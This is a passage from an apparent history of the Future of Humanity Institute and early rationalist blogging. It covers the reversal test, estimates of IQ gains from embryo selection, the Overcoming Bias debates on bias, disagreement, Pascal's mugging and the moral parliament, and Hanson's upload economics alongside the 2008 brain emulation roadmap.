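Surely no one would put poison back into the water to return the average to 100. The last row is also what we would get by using the therapy today, without the poison. If it would be bad to undo the enhancement in the story, it seems good to make it now. The difficulty of adjusting is already included, because schools and tax codes would have to adapt to the cleverer population in the story too.

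The belief that poisoning people is wrong may explain part of why people refuse to poison the water, but not all of it, since few people would volunteer for painless brain surgery to get back to 100 either. Bostrom and Ord argue only about consequences and make no claim about moral rules of this kind.

The test is weaker on questions of equality. If only the rich could afford the treatment, Bostrom and Ord would ask whether society would gain from giving the rich slight brain damage. That reply works for people who are already well off. But as they admit in a footnote, making an averagely well-off person either more or less intelligent would increase inequality, so that person's present intelligence is a local optimum for equality. They also accept that the test is less informative about very large changes.

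Rationalists took up the test as a general habit of thought. LessWrong's *Reversal test* gives the example that people who think longer lives would be bad should ask whether shorter ones would be good. EA Forum's *Reversal test* also traces the test to a checklist of rationality habits that Anna Salamon posted on LessWrong in 2012.

### Why evolution has not already made the change

Bostrom and Ord had dealt with the appeal to evolution in a few paragraphs, but Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) take it more seriously in *The Wisdom of Nature*. The human body is extremely complicated, doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair it, and a supposed improvement may have a hidden cost. They therefore ask anyone who proposes an improvement why, if the change is so good, we have not already evolved to be that way.

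They think there are three kinds of good answer. The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal on the savannah, but many people today would gladly burn more calories for more mental energy. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.

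Another good answer is that we want something different from what natural selection favours. Contraception is a disaster for an organism whose only purpose is to reproduce, but very useful to people who want to plan their families. Natural selection also did not particularly favour happiness, or more musical ability than was needed to attract a mate.

The remaining answer is that evolution could not produce the trait. A trait may need several mutations at once, each harmful or useless without the others. A genetic engineer could in principle make them all together. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often done with simple materials what engineers still can't do with advanced ones.

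The method can count against an enhancement, such as a drug that lets people sleep less. Sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists poorly understand, and the drug might interfere with them. If sleep only saved energy, the drug would probably be worthwhile now that food is plentiful. We should be more suspicious of such a drug than of an enhancement that only requires extra food.

A plausible answer removes only one general reason for distrust. Any particular drug could still have unexpected side effects, and it is easy to invent a story about prehistoric life that fits the conclusion one wants. The method is probably best for deciding what to test first. Bostrom and Sandberg revised it with Matthew van der Merwe in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). A LessWrong post, *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, applied it to methods for thinking better.

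### The embryo selection estimate

Shulman joined this line of work with *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos, and clinics already tested them for some inherited diseases. The paper estimated how much difference it would make if parents could also pick the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence. Shulman was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

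IQ in the whole population has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. Embryos from the same parents differ less. If genes with simple, additive effects account for half of the variation in IQ, and half of that genetic variation occurs among siblings, the spread among embryos is:

15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5 points

The rest of the calculation depends on how far the best of several random draws tends to lie above the average. With two draws from a bell curve, the better one is 0.56 standard deviations above average, and with ten the best is 1.54 above. Multiplying by 7.5 gives 4.2 points for choosing one embryo in two and 11.5 for one in ten. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that works through the paper, reports the same 11.5 points from a simulation of ten million couples.

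These figures assume that parents know the effect of every relevant gene. In reality they would use a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants and captures only part of the variation. If a score captures a share v of the variation in IQ, and half of that again occurs among siblings, the expected gain is:

gain = k × 15 × √(v/2)

where k is the expected best of the draws in standard deviations. The gains in IQ points are then:

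| Embryos | k | All additive effects known (v = 50%) | v = 33% | v = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 5.9 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten gives much less than ten times the gain, and no ordinary IVF cycle produces a hundred. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis that extends the 2014 estimate, puts the usual number at around five. It estimates that choosing the best of ten would gain at most about 9 IQ points using the common genetic variants that scores can measure, and about 3 points using the best genetic score available in 2016. Some embryos also fail to survive freezing, implant or reach birth, and the best one may be among them. With data from two groups of patients, the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

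Later estimates are also far below 11.5 points. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports a simulation in which the gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates 6 points for ten embryos, using assumptions deliberately generous to the technique.

Companies have gone ahead anyway. A LessWrong post, *How to Make Superbabies*, describes how a startup called Heliospect quietly began to sell embryo selection, and by 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly offering predictions of intelligence in the United States. The first baby whose parents chose an embryo using genetic scores for several traits was born in 2020, so at the end of 2026 nobody can know how well such children will do as adults. The best evidence so far is how accurately the scores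 predict differences between existing siblings.

Shulman and Bostrom predicted that choosing among a few embryos would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They thought much larger effects might come from iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in its current form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so many generations of selection could fit into a few years. Animal breeders had already discussed similar schemes for livestock. The children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them, and the scientists would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

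All of this depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect to lead to a birth until the 2030s. It also depends on people wanting it, and in surveys cited on the EA Forum, only 13% to 28% approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom noted that IVF had been about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that opinion then changed quickly.

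### Fairness, disability, eugenics and giftedness

Some benefits of intelligence come from having more of it than other people. The philosopher Søren Holm asked what would happen to the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge if everyone could go there. Bostrom and Ord replied that a cure for a disease is worth having even if everyone is clever enough to help find it.

The worry that only the rich will benefit is harder to answer. Bostrom and Ord compare enhancement with literacy, which once belonged to a small elite. Few people think it would have been better to teach nobody until everyone could learn. Sandberg adds that new technology usually becomes cheap in less than a generation. That is true of telephones, but IVF is still expensive in many countries more than forty years after it began, mainly because it takes so much skilled work. Public funding, which Bostrom and Ord also suggest, would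 be a more reliable answer.

Sandberg considered the disability movement a natural ally, since both wanted people to decide about their own bodies. Embryo selection strains this alliance because an embryo can't consent, and many disabled people take offence at the suggestion that parents should prefer a child unlike them. Supporters answer that one can want a child to be healthy without thinking less of people who are ill, as a pregnant woman does when she takes folic acid. But if parents nearly always select against a disability, people who still have it may find less support and patience.

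The bioethicist Robert Sparrow called repeated embryo selection "in vitro eugenics", in an abstract that *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* reprints. Eugenicists in the 20th century persuaded governments to sterilise people by force, and defenders of enhancement answer that they would leave the choice to parents. The difference is important, but Sandberg's own story of the cost-conscious official shows how a government could pressure people without forcing them. Critics later made the broader charge that longtermism itself continues eugenics.

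Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. He thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden" and accept their children as gifts rather than products of their design. The reversal test does little against him, because when Bostrom and Ord ask whether parents should have less control over their children than they do now, Sandel can say yes. They admit that his view may pass the test. One can doubt that parents would love a child less because they had chosen the embryo, but a thought experiment can't settle that question.

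### Why FHI moved on

By about 2010 FHI was winding down its enhancement research. According to Sandberg, the philosophical debate had settled into fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change many minds. FHI also thought that enhancement would have less effect over the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI soon grew too long for it. The EU grant had also ended by then, so FHI had less financial reason to continue the enhancement work.

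Sandberg kept working on the ethics of changing the brain, including whether people should be able to take a drug to get over a hopeless love. Shulman and Bostrom published the embryo paper four years after FHI's change of direction, and were mainly interested in how quickly such methods could change the world. Even a very successful programme would be slow, because the children would have to grow up before they could contribute to science, and a child from an embryo selected in the year the paper came out would still be at school in 2026.

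## The Overcoming Bias blog and the start of LessWrong, 2006 to 2009

While FHI was studying drugs and genes that might improve human thinking, it also lent its name to Overcoming Bias, a blog about how to think better. The blog opened on 20 November 2006 with a post by Hanson explaining how to join. He had received tenure the year before, and he says it helped that his colleagues liked seeing senators denounce him over the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson writes that tenure left him free to start blogging, at about the same time as he became a research associate at FHI.

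The founding statement on Overcoming Bias presented the forum as FHI's but said that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed the opinions in it. Anyone could comment on most posts. People who wanted to write posts had to send Hanson an essay first, so in practice he was the editor. He wanted a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts. In *Contributors*, he asked authors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience and, ideally, to keep them to a screenful of text.

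Three days after Overcoming Bias launched, another blog announced it under the title *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006). The announcement named Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey. Several of them had been arguing with one another on the Extropians list for years. But the founding statement didn't mention transhumanism, and most of the early posts covered ordinary subjects, such as overconfident managers and why most academics are on the left.

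### Who wrote the blog

LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* lists the 48 posts from the first three and a half weeks:

| Author | Posts, 20 November to 14 December 2006 |
|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 24 |
| Hal Finney | 9 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2 |
| Guy Kahane | 2 |
| Three others | 1 each |

Hanson wrote half of the early blog, and Finney wrote more than Yudkowsky and Bostrom together. Yudkowsky's share then grew quickly, and for long periods he posted almost every day. By October 2008, a reader who blogged as nameandnature was recommending Overcoming Bias to friends mainly for Yudkowsky's essays.

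Shulman's first post appeared the day after this list ends. Timelines Wiki records four short posts by him up to the end of January 2007, and no more until two longer ones on brain emulation in November 2008. In a comment on an early December 2006 post about whether self-deception makes people happier, he said he had spent several hundred dollars' worth of money and time preparing for a bird flu pandemic. He worried that he might be overestimating the risk because a pandemic would prove him more rational than the people who hadn't prepared. Hanson called his concerns thoughtful but asked for shorter comments.

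Sandberg contributed only occasionally. In *Media Risk Bias Feedback*, from August 2007, he tried to explain why an intelligent friend had become afraid of wifi. Suppose scientists publish 100 studies of a harmless technology, and 70 correctly find no danger. If journalists report all 30 alarming studies but only half of the reassuring ones, and readers notice every alarming report but only half of the reassuring ones, they will take in 30 warnings and about 18 reassurances. Readers will then demand more research, which produces more warnings.

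The public gets the wrong impression if the product of the two distortions exceeds p/(1 − p), where p is the share of studies that are right. The threshold is 19 if 95% of studies are right, but only 2.3 if 70% are. The model assumes that readers count reports without allowing for the press's preference for bad news. Sandberg cited research suggesting that the media affect people's sense of personal danger less than most people think, but argued that people can support more research on a risk without expecting it to hurt them.

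In 2008, the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down just after it started. Yudkowsky asked, half-seriously, how many breakdowns should make us suspect that running it would destroy the universe. If it would, the only people left to think about it would be those for whom it kept breaking down. Sandberg's answer was about 30 clear and unrelated breakdowns, according to *All of Anders_Sandberg's Comments + Replies*.

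### The exchange about what a bias is

Hanson had remarked in passing that bias is "just avoidable systematic error". On 25 November, in *What exactly is bias?*, Bostrom objected that this definition covers too much and too little. A woman who has never heard of overconfidence could avoid overrating herself only by learning about it. If that makes her error avoidable, then Socrates was biased because he hadn't learned about evolution. If she learns about overconfidence but still can't stop overrating herself, her error is unavoidable, yet she still seems biased.

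Bostrom tentatively defined a bias as a non-rational factor that regularly pushes a person's beliefs about a subject in the same direction. A biased belief can be true under this definition. For example, someone may think highly of herself only because humans evolved a tendency to show off, and still happen to be as good as she thinks.

Readers soon found problems with this too. One of them imagined a person who picks beliefs at random to look decisive. His beliefs don't lean in any direction, but something other than the truth determines them. Bostrom then tried defining a bias as something that shapes our beliefs without serving either accuracy or economy of thought. Hanson asked about a man who overrates his friends so that they will like him and pass on useful information. It's hard to say whether he is biased or just has a good way of getting information.

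Hanson gave his own answer on 26 November in *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?*. He argued that our minds evolved to form beliefs that make other people like and respect us, as well as accurate ones. We overrate ourselves because others then tend to rate us more highly. He proposed using "bias" for "cheaply avoidable error", and more exactly for error that people can avoid by giving up some of these other benefits. People can correct their overconfidence without studying their abilities in detail, if they accept that others will be less impressed by them. One commenter asked how much people would have to give up to avoid an error before they could stop worrying about it.

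Yudkowsky posted his answer the same evening, American time. GreaterWrong (2006), a mirror of LessWrong, dates it to the early hours of 27 November. He described biases as obstacles to truth that come from the shape of our mental machinery, rather than from a lack of information or computing power. On this view, Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, but his belief that philosophers would make the best kings would be one if it came from a universal instinct for self-promotion. Yudkowsky thought people would learn more from observed patterns of error than from an exact definition.

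None of them won the argument, and Hanson soon decided to collect examples instead. But they already saw bias differently. Hanson thought a bias usually brings some social reward, so people have a reason to keep it. Yudkowsky treated bias more like a fault in a machine, which anyone who understood it would want to repair.

### Why honest people should not agree to disagree

Many of the early posts are about disagreement and build on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Aumann considered two ideal reasoners who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and have the same priors, meaning they would believe the same things if they had the same information. He proved that if each one's opinion on some question is common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on), the two opinions must be identical.

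For example, someone picks a number from 1 to 9 at random, and Ann and Ben want to know whether it is either 3 or 4. Ann learns whether it is from 1 to 3, from 4 to 6, or from 7 to 9. Ben learns whether it is from 1 to 4, from 5 to 8, or 9. Each knows what kind of hint the other gets. The number is 1.

| Step | Speaker | Numbers the speaker thinks possible | Stated chance of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
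| 1 | Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Ben | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Ann | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Ben | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |

Ben changes his answer because Ann has kept hers. If the number were 4, Ann's hint would have been "4 to 6". She would then have worked out from Ben's answer of 1/2 that the number was at most 4, and she would have been certain it was 4. She wasn't certain, so Ben can rule out 4. They end up agreeing without telling each other their hints.

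Real people don't behave like this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Hanson and Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason, asked what that implies about them. They thank Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky for comments. In their example, John and Mary both see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevrolet. If Mary only wants the truth, she has no reason to favor her impression just because it is hers. If her eyesight is better, both she and John should give her impression more weight.

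They also describe a way to catch people failing to do this. Suppose John says the car is six years old and Mary says three. If John has taken her answer fully into account, Mary should not be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In practice she nearly always can, because he will stay close to six.

Aumann's assumptions are very strong, but Cowen and Hanson report that later researchers weakened most of them. John and Mary can be slightly unsure of each other's honesty, in which case their opinions may differ slightly. They can also be irrational in many ways, so long as each has a rational core that corrects for bias in the rest of the mind, as a chief executive corrects for biased reports from her staff. But the assumption of common priors matters a lot, because if people can rationally start from different priors, they can rationally keep disagreeing.

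Cowen and Hanson asked whether disagreements are honest, which they considered an easier question than whether they are rational. Most people seem to start by assuming that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. We disapprove of this assumption when other people make it, so by our own standards our disagreements are usually dishonest, although we deceive ourselves too well to notice. The double standard is real, though "dishonest" is a harsh word for unknowingly breaking a rule.

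Hanson later tried to address the priors directly. In *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* (2006), he argued that people should also have beliefs about where their priors came from. Suppose a man is optimistic and his sister pessimistic only because they inherited different versions of a gene, and that the gene has nothing to do with how dangerous the world is. Once he knows this, he has no good reason to trust his optimism over her pessimism. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that eight journals rejected the 2006 paper and that other authors cited it only 17 times in twelve years, far less than he thinks it deserves.

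*People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* challenges the theorem on another point. Even if rational people must all start from the same prior, they don't necessarily know that they do. John might share Mary's prior without having any way of knowing it.

### Yudkowsky's reply to the modesty argument

The practical version of this theory became known as the modesty argument. As Yudkowsky described it, two people present their arguments, find that they still disagree, and treat the disagreement as further evidence. Each then moves towards the other's estimate until they agree. He rejected the argument in a post on 10 December 2006 and doubted that it followed from Aumann's theorem. Ideal reasoners agree because each handles evidence correctly, whereas two people who compromise copy the agreement without the reasoning that makes it reliable.

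Yudkowsky's main example was a disagreement with a creationist about evolution. He didn't think he should change his view at all just because the other man was unconvinced. The danger is that creationists can say the same about him. He accepted that people who are wrong often feel just as sure, but didn't think this obliged people who are right to give up what they know.

This is convincing about creationism, where the evidence is overwhelming, but much less so about the questions on which Yudkowsky disagreed with most experts. To justify those disagreements, he has to be able to tell when experts are badly wrong, not just show that they sometimes are. A good record of past disagreements would help, and he offered a few examples in *The Rhythm of Disagreement*. One commenter found that even where his first objection was partly mistaken, he later improved on the expert's result, but Yudkowsky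 had picked the examples himself.

Shulman's first post, *Meme Lineages and Expert Consensus*, qualifies the modesty argument. Rates of caesarean section vary enormously between American regions, apparently because young doctors copy the hospitals where they train. If twenty doctors learned a rule from the same teacher, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion. Ten people who left one school of thought for another can be better evidence than a hundred who never considered leaving, so Shulman advised looking at which views experts adopt when they change their minds and which ones newcomers choose after hearing both sides.

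Finney suggested a compromise in a 2008 post about names for beliefs, according to the discussion under *In defence of epistemic modesty*. People can report both an impression, based on their own reasoning, and a belief, which also takes account of what others think. Someone might report an 80% impression that a project will succeed but a 55% belief, because her colleagues are more doubtful. Her colleagues can then use her impression without counting their own opinions twice. Effective altruists later took up this habit.

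Hanson worried most about the pleasure of sharing an unusual belief with one's friends, which he called "EVIL" in November 2008. A writer at Econlib asked whether Hanson should then stop holding meetings for the blog's readers, since this pleasure was surely one of the reasons they came.

### Pascal's mugging

In October 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he did not know how to solve. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated operations. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is too large to convey by any comparison.

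The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving 3↑↑↑↑3 lives is worth far more than five dollars. Yudkowsky was especially worried about a reasoner, such as an AI, that gives simpler hypotheses higher probability. Huge numbers can have very short descriptions, so adding an arrow makes the threat enormously worse but only slightly more complicated. Such a reasoner would spend all its time on absurd threats.

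Hanson replied in the comments that the probability should fall as the number rises. Suppose there really are N people whose lives depend on one person's choice. At most a tiny fraction of all those people can be in the position of the one who chooses, so you should think it about N times less likely that you are that person. If the chance that the stranger has such powers is otherwise 10⁻²⁴, the expected number of lives saved by paying is:

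10⁻²⁴ × (1/N) × N = 10⁻²⁴

The size of the threat cancels out, so you can keep your money. The doomsday argument uses similar reasoning, because it also treats you as a random pick from everyone who exists.

Yudkowsky thought the reply was promising but later pointed out a strange consequence. If N is 3↑↑↑↑3, the penalty is so large that no evidence a human could see would overcome it. Even if the stranger tore open the sky and showed you the machinery behind it, you would have to conclude that he was lying about the number. The penalty also counts against Bostrom's claim that people alive today can affect 10³⁸ lives per century, but that number is small enough for ordinary evidence to matter.

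In Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat, and Pascal can't find a mistake in the mugger's calculation. Pascal could avoid the conclusion by holding that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra happy days add almost nothing. But anyone who applied the same limit to whole populations would also have to care much less about the difference between a large future and an astronomically large one.

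### Bostrom's moral parliament

On 1 January 2009, Bostrom posted on the blog an idea he was developing with Ord about what to do when you are unsure which moral theory is true. You could follow the theory you think most likely, but then a theory with a 40% chance of being right might never affect anything you do. You could also multiply each theory's probability by how much is at stake according to that theory, as you would with money in a bet. That requires a common unit for, say, broken promises and lost happiness. It also leads back to Pascal's mugging, because a very unlikely theory would always determine your choice if it implied that the stakes were enormous everywhere.

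Bostrom and Ord proposed choosing between moral theories by imagining a parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom's example is a person who gives egoism a 90% chance of being true and utilitarianism 10%. The egoists mostly get their way, but the utilitarians can trade their votes on everything else for the one thing they care about most. The person might therefore live selfishly and still give part of his income to research on existential risk.

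A party with 90% of the seats would normally have no reason to bargain. So Bostrom had the delegates believe that a lottery would settle each issue, with 10% of the votes giving a 10% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes would always win. This belief gives the egoists something to gain from a deal.

The model is attractive because it gives minority theories some influence without letting them dominate. But Bostrom left out most of the details, including what bargains the delegates would reach and what would stop one group from extracting concessions by threatening to do something the others find appalling. It may also matter whether different versions of a theory sit as one party or as several. The model is perhaps most useful as a reminder to ask what would matter most for you to do under each theory you take seriously.

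### Signalling and self-improvement

Hanson's remark that beliefs help to win respect grew into a broad account of human motives. In a 2008 post he argued that politics isn't about policy, and listed similar claims, including that medicine isn't about health and charity isn't about helping. In each case, he thought, people also act to signal something about themselves, such as loyalty, wealth or concern for others. They usually don't know they are doing it, because people are more convincing when they believe their motives are noble than when they are pretending.

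Hanson's favourite example was medicine. During his years in health policy, he had been shocked by how little good it seemed to do. In a large American experiment that began in the 1970s, researchers gave some families free medical care and made others pay part of the cost. The families with free care used considerably more but were, on average, no healthier, although poor people with high blood pressure did benefit. Hanson concluded that we buy medicine partly to show that we care about one another, much as we bring food to the bereaved. The experiment doesn't establish this, because patients who overestimate what doctors can do would behave the same way. Signalling explanations are also easy to invent, so they need to predict something that simpler explanations do not.

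Yudkowsky was more hopeful. His first post on the blog, two days after it opened, compared rationality to a martial art. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* gives the post's main point as "Rationality is a technique to be trained." Much of his later writing describes techniques, such as asking what a belief leads you to expect, or noticing when you have repeated a thought without examining it.

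He knew that training would be difficult. He discussed an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding a bridge against floods. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% said it was negligent. The figure was 57% among those who were also told that a flood had then happened, and 56% among those who were told about the flood and warned to avoid hindsight bias.

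Such results fit Hanson's pessimism fairly well. He doubted that people could be honest with themselves about everything, and in his post "Don't Be 'Rationalist'" he advised them to devote "a very limited budget of rationality" to the subjects that matter most. *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014), a post on Slate Star Codex, another blog popular with rationalists, disagreed. Hanson also preferred mostly social remedies, such as betting markets, which reward accuracy whether or not traders have overcome their own biases.

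Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed over whether everyone should want to be less biased. In the December 2006 discussion of happiness and self-deception, Yudkowsky wrote that truth was sacred to him and that he felt moral indignation at compromising with bias. Hanson shared the feeling but was less willing to recommend it to others. He thought that he and Yudkowsky might have odd preferences, since evolution had probably given most people about the right amount of bias, at least for the lives their ancestors led.

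Cowen had doubts about the project. According to Econlib, he said he would rename the blog "Reaping the Fruits of Bias", and he thought that laziness and fear were often bigger problems. Econlib answered that a person with the right values and entirely true beliefs would always do the right thing, but the many smokers who want to live and know the dangers of smoking are a counterexample. In *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "continually aghast" at intelligent people like Cowen who didn't think bias mattered.

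### The move to LessWrong

By the end of 2008 Yudkowsky had written hundreds of posts and debated Hanson at length on the blog about how quickly AI would take off. Early in 2009 he moved to his own site, LessWrong, which launched in February or early March, depending on the account. According to the EA Forum, he used his old posts as its first content. He arranged them into "sequences" to be read in order, and these became the nearest thing the rationalist community had to a textbook. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog for the next three years.

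Hanson had chosen who could post on Overcoming Bias, but LessWrong let ordinary members write posts and had readers vote on them. According to Timelines Wiki, Shulman's four posts of 2006 and 2007 drew between one and five comments each. His first on LessWrong, in March 2009, drew 64. The new format may explain part of the increase, but the post was also longer and the audience had grown. The post, "Don't Revere The Bearer Of Good Info", warned readers not to overrate a writer just because they had first met other people's good ideas in his posts. The warning was timely because most of the new site's members had learned about bias from Yudkowsky.

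Hanson stayed at Overcoming Bias, but LessWrong's members kept many of his habits, such as offering bets, worrying about disagreement and explaining one another's behaviour as signalling. They took existential risk, the simulation argument and the reversal test from Bostrom, mostly from his papers, and his moral parliament from Overcoming Bias. Sandberg had less influence on the site and remained mainly an occasional commenter. Shulman wrote regularly for LessWrong until 2013. He also returned to Overcoming Bias in October 2012, when Hanson wanted more time for a book and recruited him, Katja Grace and Rob Wiblin as co-bloggers. The title of Shulman's first post as a co-blogger, "Alms is not about alms experts", borrowed from Hanson's way of talking about motives. In 2013 Hanson changed his mind and went back to running the blog alone.

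## Brain emulation and the dispute over how fast AI would take off, 1994 to 2016

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had the longest argument on Overcoming Bias. It was about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. Hanson's view dated from the early 1990s, when nine years of AI research had given him the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people had ever attempted. He thought computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone knew how to program them to think, in which case someone might copy a human mind before anyone designed an artificial one.

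### "If Uploads Come First"

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared copying a brain into software to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows both machines' languages can move the program without understanding what it is for. Similarly, researchers with good models of small parts of the brain, such as cells and the synapses that connect them, could take a brain apart, record every part and connection, and run the result as software, which Hanson called an upload. He didn't try to settle whether an upload would feel anything, but he expected it to act as if it did, which would lead many people to believe that it did.

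An upload could run faster than a person, keep backups and live in a robot body of almost any size. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as we do, and that its body would glow from the heat. But he thought copying uploads would have the most dramatic consequences. A copy of a trained lawyer could start work as soon as its computer was ready, without the 25 years or so it takes to raise and train a human one.

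Suppose human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and one of them becomes an upload. A copy of her needs $20,000 a year for hardware, power and repayments on the loan for her computer, and she thinks life is worth living if she has another $5,000 to spend. A lender can profitably finance one copy, then another, and each new copy lowers the wage a little. She stops agreeing to copies when the wage reaches $25,000. If a second uploaded lawyer would accept $22,000, copies of him will take over the work. Hanson concluded that the wage in a trade would fall to about the lowest that any capable upload would accept, and that a large share of the workers might be copies of that one person. It makes little difference if most uploads refuse to be copied, as long as a few agree and nobody stops them. As computers get cheaper, the wage can fall further.

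Total wealth can still grow. Take an economy of 100 people in which output rises with the square root of the number of workers, and in which half of the output goes to workers and half to the owners of land, buildings and machines. Uploads then enter until the wage is $25,000:

| | Before uploads | With uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 1,600 |
| Wage | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Total output | $20 million | $80 million |
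| Owners' income | $10 million | $40 million |
| Income of a human worker who owns 1% of the property | $200,000 | $425,000 |
| Income of a human worker who owns nothing | $100,000 | $25,000 |

About $30 million of the new output pays for the uploads' hardware, which leaves $50 million, far more than before. The last two rows show the difficulty for the many people who own little besides their ability to work. The change would be a disaster for them unless somebody compensated them. Hanson advised readers to prepare by buying shares and property, and perhaps by selling part of their future wages. He thought that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

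He also argued against delaying the transition. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so a later one would be more sudden and would give the first few uploads a bigger advantage over everyone who came after them.

Copying would also change what uploads wanted. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would become a small minority, and those who copied themselves just for company would eventually run out of money. Hanson expected the most numerous uploads to be those whose choices about new copies, training and rest brought the best long-term return. They would have few luxuries and little fear of death, because a copy that ended after a day would lose only that day, much as a drunk person forgets a party. Hanson offered investment advice, but Bostrom counted much the same process as an existential disaster in his "whimper" scenario of 2002, in which software minds with hobbies lose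 ground to minds that only work and copy themselves.

### The 2008 roadmap

Hanson had assumed that emulation would become possible. In May 2007 FHI invited experts on microscopes, neuroscience and computing, including Hanson, to Oxford for two days to discuss what emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It left aside economics, personal identity and most of the questions about consciousness, and divided the work into three steps.

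The first is scanning, in which technicians would preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, so most workshop participants thought each point in the image should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A complete image of a human brain at a slightly finer resolution would take up about a billion terabytes.

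The next stage is interpretation, in which software has to correct distortions, fill gaps, trace every branch of every cell, find the synapses, and estimate how each part responds to signals. This last step may be the hardest, because an electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse clearly but little of its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing this step on a piece of nervous tissue whose behaviour researchers already knew.

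The final step is simulation, in which a computer runs the model along with a simulated body and surroundings. The body and surroundings would take only a tiny fraction of the computing power.

Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that researchers can ignore everything in the brain below a certain size. One computer can imitate another by keeping track of its bits, without following every electron, because the small electrical details don't affect the logic. Emulation won't work if the brain is more like turbulent water, where small eddies change large ones and a model that ignores them goes wrong.

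Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so the roadmap lists eleven levels. Most people at the workshop guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, two hoped for something simpler, and two thought that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated when $1 million would buy a computer that could emulate a human brain at normal speed. They used a slow trend, based on ordinary computers, in which computing power per dollar rises tenfold every 6.4 years, and a fast trend, based on supercomputers, in which the same rise takes 3.7 years.

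| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small sections of each cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
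| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. This holds on the fast trend. On the slow trend, it holds only if someone spends about $1 billion on the computer, which brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049. These dates cover only the hardware. Emulation also requires scanning a brain and interpreting the scan, and neither has a similarly regular trend to extrapolate.

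### Progress since the roadmap

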